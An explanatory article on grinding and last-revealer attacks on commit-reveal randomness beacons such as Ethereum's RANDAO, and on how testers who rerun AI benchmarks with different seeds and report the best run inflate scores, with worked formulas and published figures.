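# Grinding attacks on commit-reveal randomness and the choice of seeds in AI evaluation

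## What is commit-reveal randomness, and how can it be biased?

Commit-reveal is a protocol that lets several parties who do not trust one another produce a random number they can all accept. Each party first publishes a sealed version of a secret number. Once every seal is public, the parties open them, and a fixed formula combines the numbers into one result. The idea dates from the early 1980s, and blockchains (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) now use protocols descended from it. A well-known weakness is that a party who learns the result before everyone else can sometimes change it by refusing to open a seal. In related protocols, a party can also search privately for an input that gives a better result, which cryptographers call grinding. People who test AI systems also rely on random numbers, and a tester who can repeat a test and report whichever result looks best can influence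 the outcome in a similar way.

### Why anyone needs a public random number

Anyone can generate randomness privately by tossing a coin, but it is harder to convince a stranger that the result was random. Lottery players have no reason to trust a company that draws the winning numbers in private. Election auditors who recount a sample of paper ballots need a sample that the officials under audit did not pick. Other examples, from the conference talk *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025), include games, choosing parameters for cryptographic protocols and ordering transactions on a blockchain.

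The use with the most money behind it is choosing who adds the next batch of transactions, or block, to a blockchain. A proof-of-stake system picks this proposer at random from people who have deposited some of the currency, and the proposer earns a reward. The lottery is meant to make the choice both fair and hard to predict. The Ethereum handbook eth2book, in *Part 2*, cites an argument by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that many attacks, such as spending the same coin twice, are much more profitable when proposers know in advance that their turn is coming.

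*Transaction protection by beacons* (Rabin, 1983) introduced the standard model for a public source of random numbers, called a beacon. Rabin wanted people to be able to sign contracts and send certified mail electronically, but whoever signs second can keep the other's signature without signing. He noted that such exchanges are provably impossible without a trusted intermediary, but that a beacon emitting random integers lets the parties complete them with only a small chance that one cheats the other. "Beacon" now means any service that regularly publishes fresh random values that nobody can predict or influence.

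Choi, Manoj and Bonneau (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of beacons run jointly by many computers, turn this into three requirements.

*Unbiasability* means that an attacker who controls some of the participants cannot shift the output. A protocol passes the formal test if nobody, even with the attacker's own notes, can tell an output made with the attacker's participation from one made by honest participants alone. The test includes the notes because an attacker might bias a beacon in a way that only a secret key exposes. The published values would then look random to everyone else and pass statistical tests.

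*Unpredictability* means that nobody can guess anything useful about an output ahead of time. If an attacker names a set of values beforehand, the chance that the output lands in it should exceed the set's share of all possible values by at most a negligible amount.

*Liveness* means that the output always arrives. This follows from the first requirement. Honest participants always produce an output, so an attacker who can prevent one can change the distribution of outcomes.

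In principle, a single trusted institution can offer all this. *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* (Choi, 2025) reports that the US standards agency NIST publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, but users have no way to check them. As Choi points out, a dishonest operator could encrypt a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) under a secret key and publish the results, which would look random to everyone else even though the operator could predict them all. This is why there is interest in beacons that many parties run together, without relying on any particular one to be trustworthy.

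### Three parties and a sum

The simplest joint beacon is a sum, and Choi and colleagues start from it. Three parties each pick a random number, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and announce them at the same instant. The output is

Ω = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ (mod p),

where "mod p" means that the total wraps around after p, as hours do on a clock. One honest participant is enough to make this fair. Whatever the other two add up to, a uniformly random third number moves the total to a uniformly random place on the clock face. The survey compares the scheme to rock-paper-scissors, which is more or less the same protocol with p = 3.

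The scheme fails unless the announcements are exactly simultaneous, and on a real network they never are. Take p = 100, and suppose the third party wins a prize if the total is below 50. The first party sends 37 and the second sends 85. These sum to 122, which wraps to 22. If the third party reads both messages before sending its own, it can choose any total by subtraction. To get a winning total of 10, it sends 88, because 37 + 85 + 88 = 210, which wraps to 10. The number 88 doesn't look suspicious, and the other two parties can't prevent this by choosing honestly.

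### Sealing the numbers first

The classic fix is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A party runs its number through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking string of fixed length, and publishes the string. A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the number from the string, and *binding*, meaning the party cannot later produce a different number that matches the same string.

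If the number is between 0 and 99, hashing it alone doesn't hide it, because anyone can hash all one hundred candidates and see which one matches. The party therefore draws a long random string r, called a salt, hashes the number and the salt together, and keeps both secret until the opening. Choi and colleagues note that participants can skip the salt if they draw their numbers from a large enough range.

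The protocol now has two phases:

1. **Commit.** Each party i picks eᵢ and rᵢ and publishes the commitment cᵢ = Com(eᵢ, rᵢ).
2. **Reveal.** After all the commitments are public, each party publishes eᵢ and rᵢ. Everyone recomputes the hashes. If they all match, the output is the sum as before; if any check fails, the protocol stops without an output.

This defeats the subtraction trick. When the third party commits, it sees two meaningless strings instead of 37 and 85. By the time it sees the numbers, it can no longer change its own.

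The idea goes back to *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), in which a divorced couple in different cities must decide who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a secret integer x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks it against f(x). Whether Bob guessed correctly decides the toss, and f(x) prevents Alice from changing x after she hears his guess.

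### The last revealer

A commitment binds a party to a value. It does not make the party open it.

Suppose the third party in the three-party example committed to 41, and the first two reveal 37 and 85. Before revealing its own value, only the third party can calculate that 37 + 85 + 41 = 163, so the total will be 63 and it will lose the prize. It can open its commitment and lose, or it can stay silent. If the rules tell the others to continue without its value, the total is 22 and the silent party wins. If the rules tell everyone to start again, it gets another chance to win. This is called the last-revealer attack. In the survey's terms, it is a failure of liveness that is also a source of bias.

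Penalizing participants who don't reveal their values also punishes some honest ones, because a cheat who withholds a value looks exactly like an honest participant whose connection has dropped. Choi and colleagues add a worse possibility, in which an attacker deliberately blocks an honest rival's message and the rival is fined.

Blum saw the problem in 1981. In a footnote to his protocol, he considers an Alice who dislikes the result and claims that she never received Bob's message, and a Bob who does the same to Alice. His solution was a judge who subpoenas the signed messages and forces the parties to finish. Choi writes that Blum's protocol does not address participants who abort, which is a little unfair, because Blum did address them, though with a court rather than cryptography. A court works for a divorced couple but is much less useful on an open network whose participants may be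 anonymous and live anywhere.

Adding rounds to the protocol shrinks the bias but never removes it. Choi cites a 1986 theorem by Cleve, which shows that in any coin-flipping protocol of r rounds, an attacker who controls half or more of the participants can always bias the coin by an amount on the order of 1/r. Later designs get around the theorem by adding something its assumptions leave out, such as a function that is slow to compute. Bonneau says that all distributed beacons "are essentially patches to the last revealer attack".

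### Withholding and grinding

Two different attacks tend to share one name. In *withholding*, the attacker decides whether to send a message whose contents are already fixed, as in the last-revealer attack. In *grinding*, the attacker can still choose the contents, and so privately tries many possible inputs, computes the outcome of each, and uses the one with the best result.

Withholding a message gives the attacker two options and leaves a visible gap in the record, even if nobody can prove why the message is missing. Grinding lets the attacker choose among as many options as they have time and computing power to try, and it leaves no gap because the input that finally appears is as valid as any other.

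Suppose the parties in the three-party sum drop the commitments and hash their three numbers together instead of adding them. The third party can no longer use subtraction to find the e₃ it needs, because nobody can run a hash backwards. But it can still grind, trying one value of e₃ after another until the hash comes out the way it wants. An ordinary computer can test millions of values in a second. Commit-reveal makes this search pointless because the third party must choose e₃ while the other numbers are hidden, so every value looks equally good.

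Plain commit-reveal is therefore vulnerable to withholding but not to grinding. Some blockchains have a different weakness because they use each beacon output to pick the small committee that produces the next one. Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker who steers one output can get a more favorable committee, which makes the next output easier to steer. Having participants take turns in a fixed order prevents this, but it lets attackers know far in advance which participants to knock offline.

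The blockchain Algorand runs a private lottery. Each participant combines a secret key with the last beacon output and wins a role if the result falls below a target. Anyone who could choose a key after seeing that output could generate keys until one won, so Algorand prevents this grinding by requiring participants to register their keys beforehand. Winners can still withhold their messages. This is worse than usual because only the winner knows who won, so nobody else notices that a message is missing.

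A threshold beacon such as drand, which a group of universities and companies operates, derives its output from a digital signature that the members can only make together. Any sufficiently large subset of them can make it, so one member can't change or block the output by staying silent. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that each round has only one valid signature, so nobody can grind by trying different ones.

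| Design | Open to withholding? | Open to grinding? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of openly announced numbers | Yes | Yes, by whoever announces last |
| Plain commit-reveal | Yes, by the last revealer | No |
| Private lottery (Algorand) | Yes, and invisibly | Not if participants fix their keys in advance |
| Openly announced numbers, then a slow function | No | No, if the function is slow enough |
| Threshold beacon (drand) | Not while enough members cooperate | No |

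Schemes that use deposits are harder to classify. Choi and colleagues list the original RANDAO scheme, in which a participant who fails to reveal forfeits a deposit, as immune to withholding. This assumes that participants are rational and that the deposit exceeds what they could gain by withholding. Two years later, Bonneau said in a talk that withholding is profitable in the version Ethereum runs.

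The field uses the term "grinding" more loosely than the table suggests. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) lists grinding and "selective abort" as separate threats. The *grinding attack* entry in the Cardano blockchain's glossary applies the term to an attacker who selectively withholds blocks. *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (Gaži, Quader and Russell, 2025) defines grinding broadly enough to include selective abort, as resampling the outcome several times and picking the best.

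The narrow senses blur because withholding messages can also involve a search. An attacker who controls ten late messages can send or withhold each one, and can try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in private. For Ouroboros Praos, the protocol family behind Cardano, Gaži and colleagues prove that the beacon is secure against attackers with up to about 12% of the stake, however much computing power they have. According to Cardano's own entry, the attack becomes meaningfully feasible at roughly 20%. The figures are compatible because the first is a proved guarantee and the second is a practical estimate. The narrow senses are still worth distinguishing, since a defence against one abuse may not stop the other.

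### Where the random numbers are in an AI test

A language model writes an answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The result is a *sampled answer*, and asking the same question again may well produce a different one. A formula generates the draws from a single starting number, the *random seed*. The same model, settings and seed should produce the same answer again, although small numerical differences between machines sometimes prevent this.

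Seeds also affect training, for example by setting the order of the training data. Developers save copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) throughout training. These copies are called *checkpoints*, and two saved on the same afternoon can behave somewhat differently.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and the *benchmark score* is usually the percentage that the model gets right. A *run* is one pass through the benchmark with one seed, one wording of the prompt and one checkpoint. Changing any of these will probably change the score a little. *Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to get the model to do something it should refuse, such as helping with a crime. The usual summary is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that work. A developer would like a low rate, while a researcher with a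 new attack to publish would like a high one.

Randomness beacons and AI tests can both be biased when someone sees a random outcome before deciding whether to keep it. The last participant to reveal in a beacon sees the combined result before deciding whether to open the commitment. Similarly, an AI tester can see the score before deciding whether to report it or rerun the test with another seed. The opened commitment matches its hash and the reported run really happened, but the record omits the discarded outcomes, so readers mistake the chosen one for an ordinary random draw. Karamuk and colleagues describe a case that combines the two, in which the owner of a secret AI benchmark vouches for its quality by disclosing a random sample of the questions. An owner who dislikes the sample could draw several and show the best, or abandon a bad draw and blame an unresponsive server.

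## How much does a free choice among random outcomes change the result?

Two short formulas measure the advantage of being able to discard unwelcome outcomes. One applies when a person wants a particular event to happen, such as winning the right to propose a block, and the other when a person wants a number, such as a benchmark score, to be as high as possible. Both assume that the person loses nothing by looking at an outcome and discarding it.

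### The chance of at least one welcome outcome

Suppose that each option has a probability p of being welcome, and that the options are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the others. A single option disappoints with probability 1 − p, and all k of them disappoint with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is welcome is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an honest participant has a 10% chance of winning a prize, one who can choose between two random outcomes has a 19% chance. The chance is 34% with four outcomes and 97% with 32. An extra outcome helps only if all the earlier ones have lost, so the second adds nine percentage points and the 32nd adds less than half a point.

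The rarer an outcome is, the more a free choice can improve an attacker's chance of getting it. Ten late messages give an attacker 1,024 options, and with them a 64% chance of an outcome that would normally turn up once in a thousand draws. Each extra message doubles the number of options. On Ethereum, so does each slot in the attacker's *tail*, the unbroken run of block-proposing turns that the attacker holds at the end of a cycle.

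Real options are seldom independent. If two of them always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing. If no two can succeed together, their chances add up, so four options at 10% each give 40% instead of the 34% they would give if independent. No pattern of dependence can exceed that sum. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves that independent options reach at least 63% of the highest chance possible under any pattern of dependence. The formula can therefore understate an attacker's chances, but never by more than a factor of about 1.6.

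### How high the best score will be

A benchmark score isn't simply welcome or unwelcome, so the useful quantity is how far the best of k runs will lie above an ordinary one. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the mean). The best of k independent runs then averages

μ + cₖσ,

where cₖ depends only on k.

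The higher score from two runs exceeds their average by half the gap between them. Two independent draws from the same normal distribution are 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, so the higher one averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

For more runs, the chance that all k scores fall below some value x is the chance that a single score does, raised to the power k. This gives the whole distribution of the best score, from which a computer can calculate the average. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) did this in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* for neural networks, where every training run ends with a slightly different model. They calculated that the best of five runs averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for the best of 100.

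The first ten runs add about one and a half standard deviations to the best result, and the next ninety add less than one more, because the bell curve thins out very fast. About one draw in 44 lands more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 more than three, and one in roughly 31,600 more than four. Each further standard deviation therefore takes a larger multiple of the draws already made.

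Extra runs still add a little to the gain, though. Bajgar and colleagues point out that papers usually leave out the number of runs, so a team with more computers can look better than its rivals while using the same method.

The formula also multiplies cₖ by σ, so reporting the best run favours models whose scores vary more. A model that averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points has an expected best-of-ten score of 58%, which beats the 55% expected from a better model that averages 52% with a standard deviation of 2 points. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar reversal among 25 training runs of an image generator, each sampled with ten seeds. The training run with the best single result did not have the best average.

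### When the options resemble each other

Two checkpoints saved an hour apart share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Picking the better of the two raises the score less than picking the better of two unrelated draws.

The standard way to write this, which *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses for a different purpose, splits each draw into two parts:

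Xᵢ = √ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ.

Here ρ is the correlation between any two draws, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Z₀ is luck that all the draws share, and Zᵢ belongs to one draw alone. The shared part raises or lowers every option equally, so the chooser can't gain from it. Only the separate parts differ between options, and they have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ), so the gain from choosing among independent draws is multiplied by that factor. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive the averages for equally correlated draws from those for independent ones.

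| Draws to choose from | Gain if independent | Gain at correlation 0.5 | Gain at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations above the mean. When draws have a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of ten raises the expected result less than choosing the better of two independent draws.

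In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) reports a study of classifiers on 2,047 datasets. Picking the best algorithm by its test score raised the average AUC (a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier) by 0.013, whether the pool held one, five or eleven algorithms. According to Roth, the algorithms make highly correlated errors, so a bigger pool adds almost no new draws.

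Correlation can't be the full explanation. With one algorithm in the pool there is nothing to choose, so the gain of 0.013 there must come from some other difference between the two procedures that Roth compared. Correlation should also slow the gain's growth rather than stop it. In another of Roth's experiments, with a pool of 19 configurations of three algorithms, the gain did grow, from 0.022 with five candidates to 0.040 with ten. The mathematics of correlated draws is solid, but the flat line in Roth's data is weak evidence for it.

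### Thirty questions and ten runs

In a hypothetical benchmark of 30 questions, a model always solves ten, never solves another ten, and solves each of the remaining ten half the time, with a separate random draw for each question. Its true score, the average over all possible seeds, is (10 + 5)/30, or 50%.

Only the answers to the last ten questions can change from one run to the next. Each has a ½ chance of being correct, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is ½ × ½ = ¼. Variances of independent draws add, so the number of correct answers has a variance of 2.5 and a standard deviation of √2.5, or about 1.58 questions. Out of 30 questions, that is 5.3 percentage points.

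A tester who runs the benchmark ten times and reports the best run can therefore expect a score of about

50 + 1.54 × 5.3 ≈ 58%.

The bell curve is only an approximation here, since scores come in whole questions, but it's a good one. The exact calculation gives 57.9%.

Suppose a run passes if it gets at least eight heads in ten coin flips, which happens about 5.5% of the time. The first formula then gives a 43% chance that at least one of the same ten runs passes.

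The model never solves the ten hard questions, however, so no seed can take it above 67%, and the bell-curve formula gives meaningless results if the tester tries millions of seeds. By the same arithmetic, someone who wanted the model to look bad could expect to find a run near 42%.

A longer test reduces the advantage of choosing among outcomes, but slowly. With 120 questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation halves to 2.6 points and the expected best of ten falls to 54%. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same rate for language model leaderboards, where halving the inflation of the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

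### Why new questions vary more than new answers

A common error bar for a benchmark score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 50% on 30 questions, this is 9.1 points, much more than the 5.3 points in the example. Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures how much the score would vary if the tester drew 30 new questions of the same general kind and ran the model on those.

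Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers.

In the example, the model's chance of success is 1 on a third of the questions, 0 on another third and ½ on the rest. The choice of questions contributes the variance of those chances, which is 1/6. The answers contribute a variance of ¼ on questions where the chance is ½ and zero on the others, for an average of 1/12. The total variance is ¼. Dividing each variance by 30 and taking the square root gives standard deviations of 7.5 points for the questions, 5.3 for the answers and 9.1 for both.

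A fixed list has the same ten easy and ten hard questions on every run, but a fresh list might happen to contain 14 easy ones. A tester who could draw a fresh list for every run and report the best of ten scores would expect about 64%. The usual error bar includes this variation between lists, so using it in the best-of-k formula overstates how much changing the seed alone can raise the score.

This is less reassuring when the aim is to beat another model. Suppose two models have the same chance of success on every question. Changing the questions then moves both true scores equally, so only noise in the answers can separate the models. If one developer reports a single run and the other reports the best of ten, the second will lead by eight points on average. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of real models and found that the answers usually contribute more noise to the comparison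 than the questions do. Which contributes more depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random each answer is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the questions contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.2 and the answers contributed more at 0.8.

Training seeds are a more serious exception. The calculation for the 30 questions requires a separate draw for each question. Wang notes that this holds for the seeds that produce answers but not for those that shape training. A lucky training run can improve many answers at once. If all ten coin-flip questions in the example depended on a single flip, the score would be either 33% or 67%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

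Correlation between candidate runs reduces the gain from choosing among them, but correlation between questions within a run increases it by making the runs differ more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case where the second effect was large. After a model was retrained with only the seed changed, its scores on the same 1,000 benchmark questions varied between training runs by roughly twice the ordinary sampling error of ±3.4 points.

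### Choosing luck and choosing quality

In the 30-question example, the run that scored 58% came from the same model as the other nine, so the model's expected score with a fresh seed is still 50%. The 8-point gain came entirely from choosing among random results.

A beacon attacker doesn't face this disappointment, because a beacon's output isn't an estimate of a hidden true value. If the chosen output makes the attacker the next proposer, the attacker proposes the next block and collects the reward.

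Choosing among checkpoints usually falls between these cases, because checkpoints differ in quality as well as in luck. Bajgar and colleagues give a formula for how much of the gain survives. If a developer picks the best of k models by one score and then measures the winner on a fresh test, the expected result is

μ + r · cₖσ,

where μ and σ describe scores on the fresh test and r is the correlation between the two scores. When r is 0 the choice was all luck, and when r is 1 it was all quality.

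Suppose ten checkpoints have true abilities with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each test adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. The variances add (9 + 16 = 25), so observed scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The top scorer will appear to be 7.7 points better than average. Real differences make up 9/25 of the variance, so r is 0.36, and on a fresh test the top scorer will be only 2.8 points better than average. Picking it was still sensible, but reporting its winning score would overstate its ability by almost 5 points.

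*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) draws the same distinction for competitions between classifiers, noting that the best observed score is a biased estimate of how good the best classifier is.

In the experiment with 19 configurations, Roth tried to separate luck from real differences between configurations, using the gain from choosing among ten seeds as the measure of luck. On datasets of 2,000 rows, Roth attributes 88% of the gain from picking the best of ten configurations to noise. At 10,000 rows the share is 10%, because some algorithms really are better than others and more data doesn't change that. The figure for small datasets is rough, because up to 2,000 rows, choosing among seeds gained more than choosing among configurations, so the gain from seeds is an odd measure of one part of the gain from configurations. The result for large datasets is more convincing, since the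 gain from seeds had almost vanished while the gain from configurations remained.

Public leaderboards unintentionally involve this kind of choice, because putting the highest score at the top selects for luck as well as ability. Xu and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, when it had 173 entries and two leaders tied at 79.2%. If all the entries were equally good and their scores independent, the best-of-k formula would predict that luck adds about five points to the top score. They estimate 0.9 points. The formula's prediction is too high because most entries are too weak to win by luck, and because all of them attempt the same tasks, which correlates their scores. Even so, seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

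## How far can Ethereum's RANDAO be manipulated?

The formulas for the best of k outcomes assume that an attacker can discard outcomes without penalty. On Ethereum, a proposer who withholds a contribution to the beacon also forfeits a block and its reward. Allowing for this loss, researchers have calculated that a party with a tenth of the deposited currency could propose only about 2% more blocks than its fair share. The figures are more worrying when the attacker holds a very large share of the deposits or badly wants one particular block.

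### From signatures to proposers

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. Each slot has one proposer, which may add one block. Proposers are *validators*, accounts with a deposit (the stake) of at least 32 ether. One company or pool can run many thousands of validators.

RANDAO is a 256-bit number that changes with every new block. The block's proposer signs the current epoch number with a secret key and hashes the signature. The network then combines the hash with the RANDAO value by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, if the value is 1010 and the contribution is 0110, the new value is 1100. If a slot has no block, the value stays the same.

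The RANDAO value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for all 32 slots of the epoch after next. The gap gives validators time to prepare. Each slot's proposer is drawn separately, and a party's chance of being chosen is almost exactly its share of the total stake.

This is a form of commit-reveal in which validators commit only once, by registering a public key when they join. Each signature then serves as a reveal. Ethereum's signature scheme, BLS, allows exactly one valid signature for a given key and message, so a proposer can't grind. The proposer can only publish the block, contribution included, or skip the slot.

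That protection might not survive a change of signature scheme. A large enough quantum computer could break BLS, and *EIP-8321* (Wedderburn, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal to change Ethereum's rules, points out that the planned replacement includes a random salt, so a proposer could grind by trying one salt after another. Keeping BLS would be no better, because an attacker with such a computer could work out the honest validators' keys and compute their contributions in advance. Every slot the attacker held would then give it a choice, wherever the slot fell in the epoch. A party with 20% of the stake holds six or seven slots in an average epoch, so it would usually have around a hundred outcomes to pick from.

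The proposed fix is a chain of hashes. A validator hashes a secret tens of thousands of times, publishes the last result, and then reveals the earlier ones one at a time in reverse order. This would stop grinding, but a proposer could still skip a slot. Ethereum's designers considered much the same idea years ago, under the name "hash onion", and dropped it because BLS was simpler.

### Why only the end of an epoch matters

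Skipping a slot early in an epoch doesn't help an attacker, because an honest proposer will almost certainly publish later in the epoch and change the value unpredictably. Choosing whether to skip is useful only if the attacker also controls every remaining slot. This unbroken run of slots at the end of the epoch is called the tail.

Suppose the value is 1010 when an attacker's tail of two slots begins, and that the attacker's two contributions are 0110 and 0011. There are four possible final values:

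| Blocks published | Final value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1010 |
| First only | 1100 |
| Second only | 1001 |
| Both | 1111 |

The attacker knows its own contributions in advance, so it can calculate which proposers each possible RANDAO value would select. An attacker that controls the last k slots of an epoch can choose among 2ᵏ outcomes, but all except one require skipping at least one block.

Skipping blocks to manipulate RANDAO can offset much of the gain, as a case from the live network shows. In epoch 184,869, validators belonging to Lido, the largest staking pool, held the last eight slots. *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* (Wahrstätter, 2023) simulated all 256 combinations of publishing and skipping those blocks. The validators had published all eight, and Lido received seven slots two epochs later. The best alternative would have given it 16 slots but required skipping four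 blocks, for a net total of 12. Another combination would have given it 17 slots but required skipping six blocks, for a net total of 11. About 30 independent operators ran Lido's validators, so nobody was in a position to make this choice.

Tails that long are rare. If a party holds a share a of the stake, each slot is its own with probability a, so it holds at least the last k slots with probability aᵏ. There are 225 epochs in a day, which gives these frequencies:

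| Share of stake | At least 1 slot | At least 2 slots | At least 3 slots | At least 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 times a day | every 2 days | every 5 weeks | every 39 years |
| 10% | 23 times a day | twice a day | every 4 days | every 15 months |
| 20% | 45 times a day | 9 times a day | twice a day | every 2 weeks |
| 30% | 68 times a day | 20 times a day | 6 times a day | every 2 days |

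The formula fits the real chain closely. *Forking the RANDAO* (Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, January 2025) reports counts of tails over 166,587 epochs, during which Lido held about 28.5% of the stake. The formula predicts 47,477 epochs in which Lido held at least the last slot, and there were 47,694. It predicts about seven tails of eight slots or more, and there were eight.

### The most that withholding can gain

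An attacker with a tail can pick an outcome that gives it more blocks, or one that gives it another long tail and so another wide choice later. A strategy that considers only the next batch of blocks will therefore fall short of the best possible. A party with 25% of the stake would get 2.99% more blocks than it would by behaving honestly, according to a calculation in eth2book that looks only one step ahead and considers tails of at most one slot.

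Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, found the true maximum for withholding, which for that party is 4.09%. They modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard framework for choices that affect both the present reward and later options. A full description of the attacker's situation would list every available outcome, and with a long tail there can be billions. They showed that the attacker needs to track only the length of the tail from one epoch to the next, which leaves 33 situations, for tails of 0 to 32 slots.

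The method gives each tail length a long-run value, measured in blocks. An outcome is worth the blocks it brings, minus the blocks skipped to get it, plus the value of the new tail. The computer starts with guessed values, calculates what an attacker acting on them would earn, revises the values and repeats. On a laptop, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds. A standard theorem guarantees that, within the model, no withholding strategy earns more than the resulting one.

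A party with 5% of the stake can get at most 5.048% of the blocks, one with 10% can get at most 10.19%, and one with 20% can get at most 20.68%. These are gains of 1.0%, 1.9% and 3.4% over the party's fair share. Ethereum has 7,200 slots a day, so a party with 5% of the stake would gain three or four blocks a day on top of its usual 360, and one with 20% would gain about 49 on top of 1,440.

Small parties gain little, mainly because they rarely have a tail. A party with 5% of the stake has no choice of outcome in 95% of epochs, and in nearly all the others it can choose between only two.

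The other validators lose slightly more than the attacker gains, because skipped slots stay empty. Nagy and colleagues report that an optimal attacker with 20% of the stake would leave about one slot in 340 empty. The other validators would propose 79.0% of the blocks instead of 80%.

Other blockchains have comparable weaknesses. Alpturer and Weinberg cite earlier work on private lotteries like Algorand's, where a well-connected party with 10% of the stake can propose between 10.08% and 10.15% of the blocks. The advantage is larger in Bitcoin, where miners can hide blocks they have found, which is called *selfish mining*. Nagy and colleagues report that a miner with 10% of the computing power can get 10.9% of the blocks this way under conditions that favour the attacker.

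The analysis in eth2book suggests that an attacker with less than about half the stake cannot use each tail to win a longer one until it controls whole epochs, because the tail tends to shrink from one epoch to the next however well the attacker chooses. Alpturer and Weinberg's model assumes that every epoch has at least one honest proposer. They show that an attacker with 30% of the stake could break this assumption at most about once in 150 years.

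Their other simplifications matter more. The model has one attacker, and every other validator is honest and never misses a slot. Every block is worth the same. The attacker can withhold its own blocks but can't interfere with anyone else's. The model also leaves out sync committees, which are groups of validators that RANDAO selects for a separate duty with its own rewards. Later papers have relaxed two of these assumptions, and both changes help the attacker.

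### Removing other people's blocks

Validators vote on which block the chain should continue from, and the network abandons a block if a competing branch collects more votes. A pool with a large share of the votes, and with slots in the right places, can sometimes make the network abandon an honest proposer's block, which also removes that block's contribution to RANDAO. This attack, called forking, can let the pool choose between RANDAO outcomes even when an honest validator holds one of the last slots.

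Nagy and colleagues added forking to the decision process. Forking makes almost no difference to an attacker with 10% of the stake. At 20%, it raises the attacker's share of blocks from 20.68% to 20.96%. At 30%, the share rises from 31.45% to 32.84%, which nearly doubles the gain over honest behaviour. To propose half of all blocks, an attacker needs 46.2% of the stake by withholding alone, or 42.0% by both withholding and forking.

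Forking also harms ordinary users more than skipping a slot does, because it removes transactions that people have already seen on the chain, while a skipped slot delays them. With 30% of the stake, an attacker following the best strategy found would fork in 19% of epochs.

Unlike Alpturer and Weinberg's figures, these are not an upper bound. Forking enlarges the decision process so much that Nagy and colleagues could not prove their strategy optimal, and they considered only some of the possible forks. In a forum summary of *Forking the RANDAO*, they say they expect that including the rest would raise the percentages slightly.

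### Winning one particular slot

An attacker may care more about proposing a particular block than about their average share of blocks. Wahrstätter gives the examples of a new token launch and a sale of digital collectibles, where the block's proposer decides which purchases go in first.

In *Slot a la carte*, Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) studied an attacker who knows several epochs ahead which slot it wants. The gains are far larger. According to their summary, *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a pool with 28% of the stake could win a chosen slot 65% of the time, and a coalition with 33% could win it 99.5% of the time.

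The gap between these numbers and a gain of a few per cent comes from the difference in the attacker's goal. To gain more blocks overall, an attacker has to find an outcome that gives it an unusually high total across 32 slots, and totals don't vary much. An attacker who wants one particular slot can use any outcome that assigns it that slot. With 28% of the stake, the chance of finding at least one such outcome is 48% among two independent outcomes and 81% among five.

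The attacker can also prepare by using favourable slots near the end of one epoch to secure favourable slots in later epochs, until the target arrives. The 28% pool has 24 outcomes to choose from on average. If it always had exactly 24 independent outcomes, it would almost never fail, so the 65% presumably reflects the many epochs in which it has only a few.

The percentages come from simulations of a near-optimal strategy against opponents who never react. The 99.5% figure also requires several large staking companies to conspire for the sake of one block. The 65% figure requires no conspiracy if a single party controls 28% of the stake, but when the paper was written, the only pool of that size was Lido, whose independent operators would have had to cooperate.

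### When some blocks are worth more than others

Proposers earn fixed rewards from the protocol and much less regular ones from transactions. Transaction rewards include *maximal extractable value* (MEV), the money a proposer can make by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) recalculated the gains from withholding under three patterns of uneven rewards.

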